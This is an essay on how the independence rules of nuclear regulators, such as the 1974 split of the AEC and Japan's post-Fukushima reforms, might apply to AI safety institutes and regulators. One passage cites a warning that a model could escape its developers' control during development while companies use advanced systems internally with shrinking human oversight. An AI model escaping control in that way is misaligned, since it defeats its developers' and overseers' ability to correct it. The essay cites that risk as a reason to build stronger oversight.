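# Applying the independence rules of nuclear regulators to AI regulators and AI safety institutes

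## What makes a nuclear regulator independent, and which AI bodies are being compared

A public safety body is independent if it can judge a hazardous industry on the evidence, without taking direction from people who gain when the industry grows. Independence matters most where one operator's mistake can harm people who never agreed to the risk, as in civilian nuclear power. Countries that run reactors give a public body, such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in the United States, the legal authority to license, inspect and shut down reactors. Over several decades, and after some failures, these countries have written rules that limit the influence of the ministries that want more reactors and the companies that run them. Since late 2023, several governments have set up bodies to examine advanced AI models, mostly without comparable rules.

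### Independence from whom

A reactor operator pays for a safety measure today, but the benefit is an accident that does not happen, perhaps decades later, and that nobody can identify. If an accident does happen, much of the damage falls on neighbours and taxpayers. This mismatch is why nuclear regulators exist. It also explains why they come under pressure, since almost everyone they deal with from day to day would prefer the cheaper option.

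Ministers are one source of that pressure. They want electricity, jobs and exports before the next election, and if they control the regulator's budget or can dismiss its head, they can influence its decisions without giving an order. Industry is a second source, though its influence builds more slowly. It holds most of the technical information, it employs people with the same training as the regulator's staff and may later hire those staff, and its engineers talk to the regulator every week while the public hardly ever does. The third source is the regulator's own mandate. A body that must both promote and regulate an industry has to weigh one aim against the other internally, where outsiders see only the result. Governments usually give promotion to a promotional ministry, meaning a department whose task is to expand the industry, and the conflict arises when that ministry also regulates.

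Regulatory capture occurs when these pressures lead a regulator to serve the interests of those it regulates rather than the public. It can happen without bribery, through incentives (a future job or a wish to avoid conflict), through information (the regulator knows only what the company tells it) or through a shared outlook (both sides come to believe that the plants are safe and that people who doubt it are cranks). A shared outlook is the hardest of these to detect because the captured officials are sincere.

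Independent nuclear regulators still answer to courts and to the statute that created them, and elected politicians still decide whether a country should have nuclear power. A serious objection to even this limited independence is that a body concerned only with safety may demand too much of it, because officials are blamed for approving a bad reactor but seldom for delaying a good one. The usual response in nuclear law has been to move the advocates of growth into another agency, where they can argue their case openly. This keeps the trade-off between safety and growth visible but does not remove the regulator's bias toward caution.

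### The American split of 1974

The United States began with the opposite arrangement. Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened the way to commercial reactors and required the AEC both to encourage nuclear power and to regulate its safety. According to the NRC's *Governing Legislation*, the AEC also developed and produced nuclear weapons. The NRC's *Our History* says the AEC tried to protect public health without imposing requirements so heavy that they would hold back the industry. During the 1960s a growing number of critics charged that it had been too lax on radiation standards, reactor safety, plant siting and environmental protection.

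The Senate Committee on Government Operations' *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974), the report on the Senate's bill to break up the AEC, shows how lopsided the agency had become. It calls the AEC's Regulatory Division "weak and undernourished". Regulation received $54 million of the $386 million the AEC had for developing and regulating civilian reactors in fiscal 1974. The division had 1,400 of the agency's 7,439 staff and one laboratory, in New Jersey, while the AEC as a whole owned technical facilities worth $9.7 billion.

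The same table suggests that neglect of regulation was easing before Congress acted. Funding for regulation had grown sixfold in five years, from only $9 million in 1969, while the number of plants running, under construction, on order or announced had risen from 104 to 247. But more money could not make the commissioners give regulation more attention. The committee observed that they had many times more development work than regulatory work, which was why a subordinate, the Director of Regulation, ran safety from day to day.

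Safety was only one motive for the split. President Nixon's 1971 reorganisation plan would have moved control of the AEC's research policy and funding elsewhere and left the rest of the agency, including regulation, as it was. In June 1973 he proposed a separate nuclear commission as part of a wider energy plan. That November, during a fuel shortage, he asked Congress on television to speed up the proposal so that the country could become self-sufficient in energy. He wanted an energy research agency, and the separate regulator was part of the same proposal. By then, the NRC notes, supporters and critics of nuclear power agreed that the two duties belonged in different agencies. Supporters presumably saw that distrust of the regulator also hurt the industry.

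The administration's bill, as first introduced, would have done little for the regulator beyond moving it. As the Senate committee described it, the bill would have renamed the AEC the Nuclear Energy Commission and kept the Regulatory Division intact. The new body would have had to rely for safety research on outside contractors or on staff of the development agency it had just left. The committee's rewritten version required Senate confirmation of the commissioners, a balance between the parties, and expertise on the commission in reactor safety, health science and environmental science. It removed the post of Director of Regulation, so that the heads of the main programmes would report straight to the commissioners. It gave the regulator its own research office and guaranteed its staff access to the development agency's information. It also required the commission to report abnormal events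 at licensed plants promptly to Congress and the public. The committee's reasoning on research is relevant to AI, because it thought the separation was incomplete as long as the regulator could only evaluate studies done by the side that promoted the technology.

President Gerald Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on 11 October 1974. *Atomic Fission* (2025), a history by Wellock and Boyle, the official historians of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the Department of Energy, describes how the act split the Atomic Energy Commission into the NRC and the Energy Research and Development Administration. Both agencies opened on 19 January 1975. The development agency became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977. The NRC and the Department of Energy both survived attempts to dismantle them in the early 1980s.

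On 28 March 1979, four years after the NRC opened, about half the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted, releasing little radiation. President Carter's commission of inquiry, led by John Kemeny, concluded that some of the AEC's promotional outlook persisted in how the NRC regulated. The Senate committee had noted in 1974 that nearly all of the NRC's staff and functions would come from the AEC's old Regulatory Division, and the staff kept some of their old habits after the move.

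### Japan before and after Fukushima

The 2011 Fukushima disaster led Japan to separate nuclear regulation from promotion. From 2001, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) had licensed and inspected the country's power reactors as part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, whose energy agency promoted nuclear power. A separate Nuclear Safety Commission, attached to the Cabinet Office, reviewed NISA's work but could not order operators to do anything.

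On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut the power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. The Japanese parliament appointed a commission of inquiry, chaired by Kiyoshi Kurokawa, which interviewed more than a thousand people. In July 2012 the commission called the accident man-made and attributed it to collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO).

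The inquiry is useful because it explained why the regulators failed to act. It found that by 2006 both the regulators and TEPCO knew that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cause a total loss of power. NISA also knew that TEPCO had not prepared for this, but gave it no specific instruction to do so. The commission attributed this to a shared interest. Regulators and operators had told the public for years that the plants were safe, so a tough new requirement would have amounted to admitting that they had not been, and might have led to lawsuits or a shutdown. The operators also knew far more about their plants than NISA's officials did, and they used that advantage, partly through the industry's federation, to delay or soften new rules.

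The inquiry's findings suggest that NISA's position inside the industry ministry only partly explains these failures. The inquiry also faulted the Nuclear Safety Commission, which sat outside the ministry, and found that the regulators lacked expertise and commitment as well as independence. Moving a regulator out of a ministry does not give it the expertise it needs to inspect companies that know more than it does. Japan's reform therefore dealt with staff as well as organisation. The Nuclear Regulation Authority, which replaced both bodies in September 2012, is a commission whose members decide independently, and the law that created it also addressed the return of staff to ministries that promote nuclear power.

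### The international duty to separate

States adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety, the main treaty in this field, in Vienna on 17 June 1994 (Centre for International Law, *1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety*, 1994, unofficial copy), years before the Fukushima accident. Article 8 (reproduced in IFRC, 2020) requires each state to have a regulatory body with adequate authority, competence, money and staff to do its job. Each state must also take "appropriate steps" to ensure "effective separation" between the regulator's functions and those of any organisation that promotes or uses nuclear energy. These organisations include the operators, which in many countries belong to the state.

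The wording is open to interpretation. It requires separate functions, so a government can claim to comply even if the regulator and the promoter report to the same minister, as long as their work is kept separate. Each state initially decides for itself what "appropriate steps" means. No court hears complaints from the public under the treaty. The parties check one another by writing national reports and asking questions about them at review meetings. Japan was a party to the Convention throughout NISA's existence.

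The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental organisation that writes the world's reference standards for nuclear safety, is more demanding. Its standard on the legal framework for safety calls on governments to make the regulatory body effectively independent in its safety decisions and functionally separate from entities whose interests could unduly influence it. This covers staff, money, freedom from political and economic pressure, and the right to report directly to the highest levels of government. The IAEA also accepts that a regulator will never be wholly separate from the rest of the state. The standard is not a treaty, although many countries model their laws on it and invite IAEA teams to review them. These reviews also have limits. A team that visited Japan in 2007 judged that NISA was effectively independent of the ministry's energy agency and suggested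 that the law could show this more clearly.

### Formal and actual independence

The reviewers of 2007 and the inquiry of 2012 could reach such different verdicts partly because "independent" can mean two things. Formal independence is protection written into law, such as fixed terms for the leaders, a separate budget or a bar on ministerial instructions. Actual independence is the body's demonstrated ability to reach and publish decisions that government or industry dislikes. Readers can check formal independence in a statute, but they have to judge actual independence from the body's record, such as whether it has refused a licence, closed a plant for repairs at an inconvenient time, or published a critical report on schedule with its conclusions intact.

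A regulator that has never refused an application may be weak, or its requirements may be so clear that bad applicants withdraw before a decision. A single unwelcome ruling on a minor matter is weak evidence of independence, because the regulator risks little by making it. Stronger evidence is a decision that seriously hurt the interests of someone powerful, after which the regulator's leaders kept their jobs and their budget.

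Formal rules alone do not make a regulator independent in practice, because they cannot supply expertise or nerve. In 1979 the NRC had its own statute but still held many of its predecessor's attitudes. Legal protection still matters because a body without it can act independently only as long as its minister tolerates it, and that tolerance is likely to run out when the decision matters most. A fixed term or a rule against secret instructions slows interference and usually forces it into public view. The rules are worth having for the years when a minister wants to interfere, but they do not prove that the body is working.

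### The AI bodies

Applying these rules to AI requires distinguishing between four kinds of body. An AI regulator has legal power to demand information, issue orders or impose penalties on AI developers. An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and researches their risks, usually without power to compel or forbid. An auditor checks a company against a standard that someone else wrote and gives an opinion, often for a fee that the company pays. An adviser, such as Japan's former Nuclear Safety Commission, offers judgments that the decision-maker is free to ignore. People call all four "oversight", but they differ in what happens when a company refuses to cooperate.

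Five public bodies recur in the comparison. All of them deal with frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models.

- CAISI is the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025 (hence the abbreviation) and took the name CAISSI in 2026, a year that exposed how little legal protection it has.
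- UK AISI, the UK AI Security Institute, was the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. It tests models, often before release, and publishes research from within the British government's technology department.
- The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission and supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model and impose fines, which makes the Office the only one of the five that belongs to a regulator.
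- Japan's AI Safety Institute, opened in February 2024, works on evaluation methods and guidance. It sits in a public agency under the same ministry that once housed NISA.
- South Korea's AI Safety Institute opened in November 2024 inside a state-funded research institute. The country's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, leaves enforcement to the science ministry.

Most of these bodies can test models but cannot compel companies, which is the central difficulty in borrowing from nuclear law. The independence rules for nuclear regulators protect a licensing decision. A reactor may not run without a licence, and the Convention on Nuclear Safety requires its parties to have enforcement measures that include suspending or revoking one. A new plant therefore stays off while the NRC reviews it. AI institutes see models by agreement with companies, which can release a model before the institute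 finishes testing it. Delay costs the reactor builder money, but in AI testing it mostly reduces the institute's chance to influence the release. The institute also needs the company's goodwill to see the next model, so a harsh finding can jeopardize that access, a risk a licensing body does not face. Under Article 8 of the Convention, an institute without a legal framework to implement would hardly count as a regulatory body.

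There is good reason to protect a testing institute's independence even if it cannot forbid anything. The case against doing so is reasonable but weaker than it looks. Such an institute makes few enemies, so ministers and companies have less reason to put pressure on it, and legal protections might slow down a small team that relies on moving fast. But governments and customers may act on its report that a model is dangerous, or on word that it found nothing alarming, which gives others a reason to try to influence its findings. Because it has no licence to withhold, it also depends almost entirely on its credibility. A legislature that later decides to create an AI regulator will be tempted to build it out of the existing institute, as Congress built the NRC out of the AEC's Regulatory Division, and the new regulator would inherit the institute's staff and their habits.

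Six safeguards make up the nuclear approach, in the order in which someone designing a body would meet them:

1. **Place and mandate:** where the body sits in government, and whether it also has the task of promoting the industry.
2. **Leadership:** who appoints the people in charge, for how long, and on what grounds anyone may dismiss them.
3. **Money:** who pays, and who can cut the budget after an unwelcome decision.
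4. **Expertise:** whether the body has technical support and advice that do not come from the companies it examines.
5. **Staff:** who may work for it, which former employers they may deal with, and where they may go next.
6. **Publication:** what goes on the public record, and who can stop it.

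## How to test whether a nuclear safeguard fits AI

The six safeguards were developed for nuclear reactors and the nuclear industry. A government that copies one into an AI body without knowing why it worked for reactors may not get the protection it provided there. But some of the safeguards have very little to do with reactors, so dismissing all six because AI is not nuclear power would be just as careless. A fixed term, for example, protects an official from a minister, and ministers behave much the same whatever the official regulates.

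A designer can take the safeguards singly and put each one through four steps:

1. Name the failure that the safeguard prevents. "Capture" is too vague to check, while "the operator chooses what the inspector sees" is precise enough.
2. List the conditions that make the safeguard work, including those that nuclear engineers take so much for granted that nobody writes them down.
3. Check each condition for AI. Where one is missing, find out whether a legislature could supply it.
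4. Keep the safeguard if its conditions hold. Adapt it if AI oversight faces the same failure but lacks one of the conditions. Drop it if the failure does not arise in AI, or if nothing workable can replace the missing condition.

When testing whether a nuclear safeguard fits AI, it helps to separate the differences a legislature could remove from those it could not. CAISI cannot stop a company from releasing a model, and software costs almost nothing to copy. Both facts weaken the comparison with reactors, but Congress could give CAISI that power next year, while no law will keep software in one building.

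A weakness of the test is that it assumes the safeguard prevents something. Governments often adopt rules after a scandal and keep them because nobody wants to be the one who abolished them. A designer therefore also needs evidence that a safeguard works in nuclear regulation before deciding whether it will work for AI.

### Resident inspectors

The NRC permanently stations inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant in the United States. The operator must give them an office and the same immediate access as its employees, and may not warn staff that an inspector is coming. The inspectors walk through the plant, watch the control room, read the logs and follow up on anything that looks odd.

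These safeguards prevent the operator from controlling what the regulator sees. A company that knows the date of an inspection can tidy up beforehand, and its written reports cover only what it chose to record. A plant can also decline slowly, as maintenance is postponed and staff stop reporting faults, without any single event that would prompt an inspection.

Stationing inspectors permanently at each nuclear plant relies on several conditions. The hazard stays in one place, and a trained person can see much of its state by walking around. The inspector has a legal right to enter, and the agency can order a shutdown. The licence sets out how the plant should run, so inspectors can recognise departures from it. The country has few enough sites (54 in the United States) to afford permanent staff at each. The inspectors also stay loyal to the regulator after years among the people they watch,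 which the NRC encourages by rotating them.

AI does not meet the condition about place. A developer may train a model in one state and run copies of it in several countries, while the researchers who change it work from laptops in different cities. An inspector would learn little from walking around the office, because the evidence is in training logs, test results, accounts of what the model did inside the company, and messages in which staff discussed whether a worrying result mattered.

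CAISI and UK AISI have no right to enter AI developers' sites, though a statute could create one, and the European Commission's power to demand information already goes part of the way. AI developers do not run their models under anything like a reactor licence, so an inspector would often have to judge a company against its own safety policy, which the company can rewrite. There are fewer frontier developers than American nuclear plants, so the number of sites is not an obstacle. Keeping inspectors loyal to the regulator would be harder, because those few companies can offer them much better salaries.

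The nuclear practice of placing resident inspectors at each plant should be adapted for AI. A public body should keep a permanent team for each developer, staffed by people who know the company well and can inspect it without notice. Instead of a desk on site, the team needs continuing access to the company's records and to the models it uses internally. It should go to the company's premises for the most sensitive work, such as examining a model's weights (the numbers learned in training that make up the model), because keeping a second copy in a government building would give thieves another place to steal them from.

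Bank supervision suggests that assigning staff to individual AI companies is practical. In 2014 the US Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 staff assigned to each of the eight largest American bank holding companies, and British bank supervisors mostly work without permanent desks in the banks. But the law must first give the staff a right to demand records, because otherwise the company controls what they see.

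### Evidence that legal protection produces independence

It is easy to see how a resident inspector works, but most of the other safeguards rest on two less obvious claims: that legal protection makes a regulator independent in practice, and that an independent regulator does better work. Political scientists have tested both claims, mostly on market regulators.

Hanretty and Koop (2012), in *Shall the law set them free?*, collected the dates on which 321 chief executives of 87 agencies in 17 West European countries took and left office. The agencies dealt with competition, finance, energy, telecoms, medicines, food safety and the environment, and none was a nuclear safety regulator. Because they could not observe political pressure directly, Hanretty and Koop inferred it from how often a new chief executive arrived within six months of a change of government, and from the overall turnover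 rate of chief executives. They compared these measures with a score for legal protection, based on items in each agency's statute such as term length, grounds for dismissal and control of the budget.

After controlling for other influences, Hanretty and Koop found that agencies with stronger legal protection were more independent in practice, but the effect was modest. An increase of one standard deviation in legal protection, roughly the typical gap between two agencies, went with an increase of about 0.2 on a scale of actual independence that has a standard deviation of 0.82. A change of one standard deviation in the strength of a country's rule of law, about the difference between Spain and the United Kingdom, had by far the largest effect. Agencies were also more independent where a government needed the consent of several parties or institutions before it could act. Hanretty and Koop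 illustrate the limits of legal drafting with the Greek financial regulator. To become more independent than its German counterpart, it would need the third-highest legal protection in the sample, and Greece would also have to match Norway's rule of law.

Even this modest result is fragile. The simple correlation between legal and actual independence was only 0.03, so the relationship appears only after statistical adjustment. When Hanretty and Koop counted departures within nine or twelve months of a change of government instead of six, the effect of legal protection narrowly missed even a lenient threshold for statistical significance. The more serious limitation for AI is that they measured only independence from politicians, so a chief executive who stayed in office for twelve years while doing what the industry wanted would score very well.

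*The independence of regulatory authorities* (Gilardi and Maggetti, 2010) reports a smaller comparison of 16 regulators, which used a broader set of signs of independence in practice. Legal protection explained about 5 per cent of the variation in practical independence, and its estimated effect was smaller than the standard error. Germany's financial regulator and Sweden's competition authority were more independent in practice than on paper, while Sweden's financial regulator and the Dutch telecoms agency had strong legal protection but little independence in practice. Gilardi and Maggetti conclude that legal protection is neither necessary nor sufficient. With only 16 cases, though, a modest effect would be hard to detect, so the two sets of results are compatible. The signs they list are also useful for judging an AI body, because they include how often people move between regulator and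 industry, how often the two sides meet, and whether the budget is large enough for the job.

The evidence on nuclear regulators is thinner. The conference paper *Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority* cites a 2018 dataset by Jordana and colleagues to show that nuclear safety agencies tend to be weaker and less independent than regulators in other sectors. Drawing on documents and interviews, the paper attributes the ability of Japan's post-Fukushima regulator to resist pro-nuclear pressure to its in-house expertise and its distance from the rest of the civil service. Japan is a single, unusual case. Legal status and practice also differ in India, where courts have consistently deferred to the country's atomic regulator even though it lacks independence in law. Legal protection can also change after enactment. *National de-delegation in multi-level settings* (Rangoni and Thatcher, 2022) describes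 how European politicians gave powers to independent agencies and later began politicising them.

Evidence about results is weaker still, and comes from competition authorities. *Political Independence, Accountability, and the Quality of Regulatory Decision-Making* (2016) compares authorities in 30 OECD countries between 2005 and 2014, using ratings of their work that a specialist publisher based partly on expert opinion. Authorities with more legal independence were rated higher, as were those with more staff, wider powers and a capable civil service around them. Authorities with stronger duties to answer to politicians were not. The paper also notes that the belief in independent regulators had "hardly been tested". LSE's *Delegating political powers to regulatory agencies does not guarantee better policy enforcement* (2015) reports that the independence of competition authorities had no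 significant effect on foreign investment or inflation. Both findings could be true, because investment and prices depend on much more than the quality of a regulator's analysis.

None of these studies measured safety, and I doubt one could for reactors, because Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima are too few accidents to compare countries by their statutes. The case for legal independence in nuclear safety therefore relies on inquiries after accidents, reasoning about incentives, and modest results from other sectors. I would still write the protections into an AI statute, because a legislature can change a statute far more easily than it can change a country's respect for law. But the evidence gives no reason to rank those protections above a decent budget, skilled staff and the power to compel.

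### Where AI differs from reactors

A nuclear reactor sits in one building, and a regulator can have it shut down. A general-purpose AI model can write software, summarise medical notes and find security holes, and its maker can run thousands of copies at once. If the maker publishes the weights, anyone can keep a copy, and no regulator can recall those copies. This weakens every safeguard that relies on the power to shut a system down.

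The rule on place and mandate is even harder to apply to AI. The Convention on Nuclear Safety separates a regulator from the bodies that promote or use nuclear energy, which are usually an energy ministry and some power companies. But almost every ministry uses AI, including the finance ministry that sets the regulator's budget. An AI regulator can't be separate from all users, so the rule has to cover only the ministries charged with growing the AI industry and the public bodies with large contracts with, or investments in, frontier developers.

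Training a frontier model depends far more on physical infrastructure than copying one does. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that training needs huge, visible and expensive facilities, and he projects that a single run in 2030 could draw five gigawatts, as much as the largest nuclear plants produce. The supply of advanced chips is also unusually concentrated. By his count, many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while each of the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters jointly control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. This supports using nuclear-style safeguards to find and stop training runs, but it is little help with a model that has already left the developer's facilities. Belfield also accepts that his case would weaken if better algorithms cut the computing needed, if developers could spread training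 over many sites, or if larger runs stopped producing better models.

Having few developers makes AI oversight easier in some ways. Belfield expected international governance to concentrate on five to ten companies, few enough for a government to afford a permanent team for each. But a fee-funded regulator would depend on a handful of payers, and its employees would have few likely next employers. An inspector who has seen dozens of reactors can also spot an unusual one, which is much harder with four or five companies that each do things their own way.

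The fast pace of AI development does the most harm to safeguards for expertise and publication. The NRC first licenses a reactor for up to 40 years, and an engineer can spend a career on one design. Frontier developers replace their best models within months, so a test report that takes a year to clear may describe a model that its maker has already withdrawn. A reactor specialist loses little expertise during a two-year cooling-off period, but an AI specialist could end up badly out of date. Protections for a regulator's leaders still work at this pace, and may matter more when a government is in a hurry.

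Nuclear regulators also have an agreed way to express danger. Core damage frequency is the estimated chance, per year of operation, that a reactor's core will overheat badly enough to suffer serious damage. Analysts list the events that could start an accident, estimate how often each occurs, multiply by the probability that the safety systems then fail, and add up the results:

core damage frequency = Σ (yearly frequency of event *i* × probability that the safety systems fail after event *i*)

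Suppose a plant loses outside power once in 20 years and its backup cooling then fails once in 1,000 times. The chance of core damage from that sequence is 0.05 × 0.001, or one in 20,000 a year. The NRC's usual benchmark for all sequences combined is one in 10,000. The estimate is reliable only if the list of events is complete, as Fukushima showed, but outsiders can check the arithmetic.

Nobody can yet do this calculation for a frontier model, because nobody has a credible list of starting events, let alone their frequencies. Governments use the size of the training run as a proxy. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and Belfield describes a threshold of 10^26 as a common standard for extra scrutiny in 2024. He defends using these thresholds as a proxy because developers often discover what a model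 can do only after training it. That is a fair defence, but the size of a training run is a poor guide to how likely harm is.

The missing measure weakens leadership, expertise and publication. Without an accepted measure, a minister who wants to remove an inconvenient official can more easily call the official's judgment incompetent, and outside experts cannot check a conclusion that has no agreed method behind it. But a regulator can start work before the measure exists. The first full study of this kind for American reactors appeared in 1975, after Congress had created the NRC, and until then regulators relied on engineering rules and safety margins. An AI body can begin the same way if it publishes its rules and its reasons.

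Expertise is harder to supply. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) observe in *Catastrophic Liability* that companies, or evaluators they hire to test finished products, do most of the checking of safety claims. NISA was at a similar disadvantage, but a nuclear regulator can commission experiments on fuel and components at public laboratories. An AI institute cannot build its own frontier model to experiment on, so it needs the company's model and usually the company's help in running it. The safeguards on technical support and staff are both weaker as a result, because the people who know most work for the companies or recently did. Better pay would help with staffing, and a statute can require companies to provide access to their models.

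A reactor cannot melt down before the operator loads the fuel, which gives the regulator an obvious point at which to make a decision. Kierans and colleagues argue that the dangers of AI begin during development, when a model could escape its developers' control or be stolen. They also warn that companies may use their most advanced systems internally for long periods to speed up research, with wide permissions, shrinking human oversight and no outside regulator watching. A safeguard tied to release, such as a test before launch or a public file opened when a company submits an application, would miss these risks.

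Belfield's scheme would move the checks earlier, with notice and a risk assessment before a large training run, independent tests during the run, and eventually a regulator's permission before release. A company could still use the finished model internally while it waited for permission, so the regulator's mandate would have to cover internal use explicitly.

Governments want AI for intelligence and defence as well as for growth. Nuclear separation rules are mostly meant to keep regulators independent of ministries that promote the industry. A defence ministry that depends on an AI model has just as much reason to dislike a finding against that model, and can also classify the finding. Both the oversight body's place in government and its power to publish are therefore at risk. Nuclear history offers some encouragement, since the AEC built nuclear weapons and Congress still took regulation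 away from it. But some current proposals could bring development and regulation back together. Belfield suggests that the United States and its allies could develop frontier AI jointly with companies, which he thinks could be safer and more legitimate than leaving it to either companies or single states. Unless the regulator sat firmly outside the project, governments would be both building and judging the technology, as the AEC once did.

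AI also lacks a long accident record. The inquiries into Three Mile Island and Fukushima gave reformers findings about particular regulators, and public anger helped them win votes. Without such a record, a legislature has to protect an AI body against failures it can only infer, and a minister can call the protections excessive. But a government can recognise a conflict of interest before a disaster, as Congress did when it split the Atomic Energy Commission more than four years before Three Mile Island.

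### What researchers have done with the nuclear analogy

Knowing how the nuclear comparison breaks down can be useful too. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history or policy for lessons about AI. She searched academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language writing that paired AI with terms such as "arms control" and "nonproliferation", screened the results by title, abstract and introduction, and followed up reference lists. She kept works that focused on AI risk or governance, drew explicitly on the nuclear domain and made recommendations, and left out those that discussed the analogy without engaging properly with a nuclear case or theory.

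Hatz sorts the works into four problem areas:

- The early years of a transformative technology, including attempts by physicists to keep fission research secret and the failed American plan of 1946 for international control of atomic energy.
- International security, where writers borrow ideas about deterrence and arms races.
- International institutions and agreements, with the IAEA as the favourite model and verification as the recurring difficulty.
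- Safety regulation within a country, which draws on bodies such as the NRC and on nuclear liability law.

She concludes that critics who reject the analogy because the two technologies differ overlook most of its uses. People use nuclear history to describe strategic problems, to warn against arrangements that failed or would fail for AI, and to make ambitious proposals easier to discuss seriously. None of these uses requires AI to resemble uranium closely. Much of the writing about an "IAEA for AI", for example, is valuable because it explains why a copy would not work, since software is harder to monitor than nuclear material and the IAEA has had trouble with enforcement itself.

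Hatz's conclusion is persuasive about warnings, but it depends partly on which works she selected. Her set of 43 would have left out a sceptic who dismissed the analogy in general terms without working through a nuclear case. The review also shows how scholars use the analogy, but it does not show that this improves AI governance. Hatz repeats several authors' caution that history happened only once, so we cannot see what would have happened otherwise. She adds that AI may change so fast that the most relevant nuclear comparison shifts before researchers have finished with the last one.

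Kierans and colleagues cite research by Juraku and Sugawara, who found that Japanese nuclear governance before 2011 encouraged the "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge even while procedures were formally correct. An AI company and a friendly ministry could overlook uncomfortable knowledge in the same way.

Of Hatz's four areas, domestic safety regulation is the most relevant to the design of a regulator. The work in this area is relatively new and, in her judgment, quite optimistic. It recommends that developers show in advance that risks stay below set limits and decide beforehand which incidents they must report. It also recommends one outside body with a clear mandate and deep technical expertise, supplemented by private auditors. None of the lessons she collects there concerns the terms of office, budgets or hiring rules that protect a regulator from its own government and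 from the companies it regulates.

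## Choosing the body's place in government and its mandate

The department that houses an oversight body can usually tell it what to work on, set its budget, change or withhold its reports, and close it down. A department that wants the industry to grow has reasons to use all four powers, which is why nuclear law calls for separation. Whoever chooses a home for an AI body therefore needs to know who would hold each power and what other goals they have.

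### From a ministry unit to a standalone agency

A unit inside the ministry that promotes the industry has the least protection. UK AISI was one from 2023 until July 2026, in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which also ran the government's plans for AI growth. The minister could direct it as he liked. As technology secretary, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of a Commons committee that he had renamed the institute, that it would not work on bias or freedom of speech, and that he had "instructed" it to take a leading role in testing models from anywhere, open or closed. He gave respectable reasons on the record, but no law would have stopped a successor from telling the institute to leave one company's models alone, or required the successor to disclose it. Such a unit is funded from the department's own budget, and ministers can withhold its reports or abolish it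 without a vote in Parliament.

Governments choose this arrangement because it is quick and gives the unit access to ministers. Britain opened AISI without passing a law. In *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the news site Transformer judged in mid-2026 that AISI had more influence across the British government than CAISI had in Washington. It pointed to personal links, as AISI's chief technology officer was also the Prime Minister's adviser on AI.

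An arm's-length body is a separate legal entity with its own head, sponsored by a government department. Britain's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation, has been one since 2014. The Energy Act 2013 lets ministers give it general directions, but they may not ordinarily direct how it uses a regulatory power in a particular case. It publishes on its own authority, and closing it would normally take legislation. Its sponsor is the Department for Work and Pensions, which is not responsible for building power stations. The sponsor still has a say over funding and appointments, so the choice of sponsor matters almost as much as the legal form.

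Several AI institutes lack this protection, although they appear to have it. CAISI sits inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a scientific agency with its own statute, and the Japanese and South Korean institutes also sit inside public bodies. In each case the law protects at most the host, and the host's managers or the department above them can reorganise the small unit. The White House removed CAISI's new head in April 2026, four days after he started, despite NIST's long reputation for staying out of politics.

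Moving the body to another department gives the same controls to a minister with different interests. After Fukushima, Japan placed its new Nuclear Regulation Authority under the environment ministry, and the law let the commissioners decide independently, so the authority did not have to rely on the environment minister's goodwill. A new minister may not care enough about the body to fight for its budget, though. Moving also takes time and loses staff. Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* cites an estimate by the Institute for Government, a think tank, that each new British department costs at least £15 million to set up, and far more in lost productivity. Ian Hogarth, who chairs AISI, warned in the same article that civil servants leave when governments reorganise them at random. AISI had roughly 100 employees in May 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Inside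 the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, so a few resignations on one testing team could hold up its work.

A standalone agency such as the NRC has no department above it. Congress sets its budget, the commission issues its own decisions and reports, and only an act of Congress can abolish it. The President still chooses the commissioners and proposes the budget. Since February 2025, an executive order has also required independent agencies to send significant draft rules to the White House for review. A small standalone agency has no cabinet member to argue for it when money is short.

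The extra distance is worth those costs for a regulator with the power to stop a model, because its decisions will anger ministers as well as companies. An institute that only tests models needs less distance. It would have most of the protection it needs if it were an arm's-length body, could not be given directions about particular models, and had a sponsor with no growth target. It could still share payroll and buildings with a larger organisation.

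### Where the AI bodies sit in 2026

The table shows where eight governments, counting the EU as one, have placed their AI bodies. For Japan, South Korea, India, Canada and Australia, it lists each institute's host at its founding.

| Body | Host | What the host wants from AI | The body's own statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Cabinet Office since July 2026; DSIT before that | It leads AI strategy and the civil service's adoption of AI | None |
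| CAISI (US) | NIST, in the Commerce Department | Commerce's main mission is economic growth | None; a bill in Congress would create one |
| EU AI Office | The European Commission's digital directorate-general (DG CONNECT) | It funds AI research and supports European AI companies | A Commission decision of 2024 created it; the AI Act gives enforcement powers to the Commission |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute | Information-technology Promotion Agency, under the economy ministry | The ministry runs industrial policy | None |
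| South Korea's AI Safety Institute | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, under the science ministry | The ministry promotes AI and also enforces the AI Basic Act | The AI Basic Act lets the minister run such an institute |
| India's AI Safety Institute | IndiaAI Mission, under the electronics and IT ministry | The mission pays for computing power and start-ups | None |
| Canada's AI Safety Institute | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | The department exists to help industry grow | None |
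| Australia's AI Safety Institute | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | The department exists to help industry grow | None |

Every host in the table has a stake in the growth of AI. Most of these bodies are not regulators, so none of these governments is breaking a rule it accepted for AI. A nuclear regulator housed this way, however, would have to show by other means that its functions were separate. South Korea and the EU come closest to the old Atomic Energy Commission, because in each, one institution promotes AI and can also penalise AI developers.

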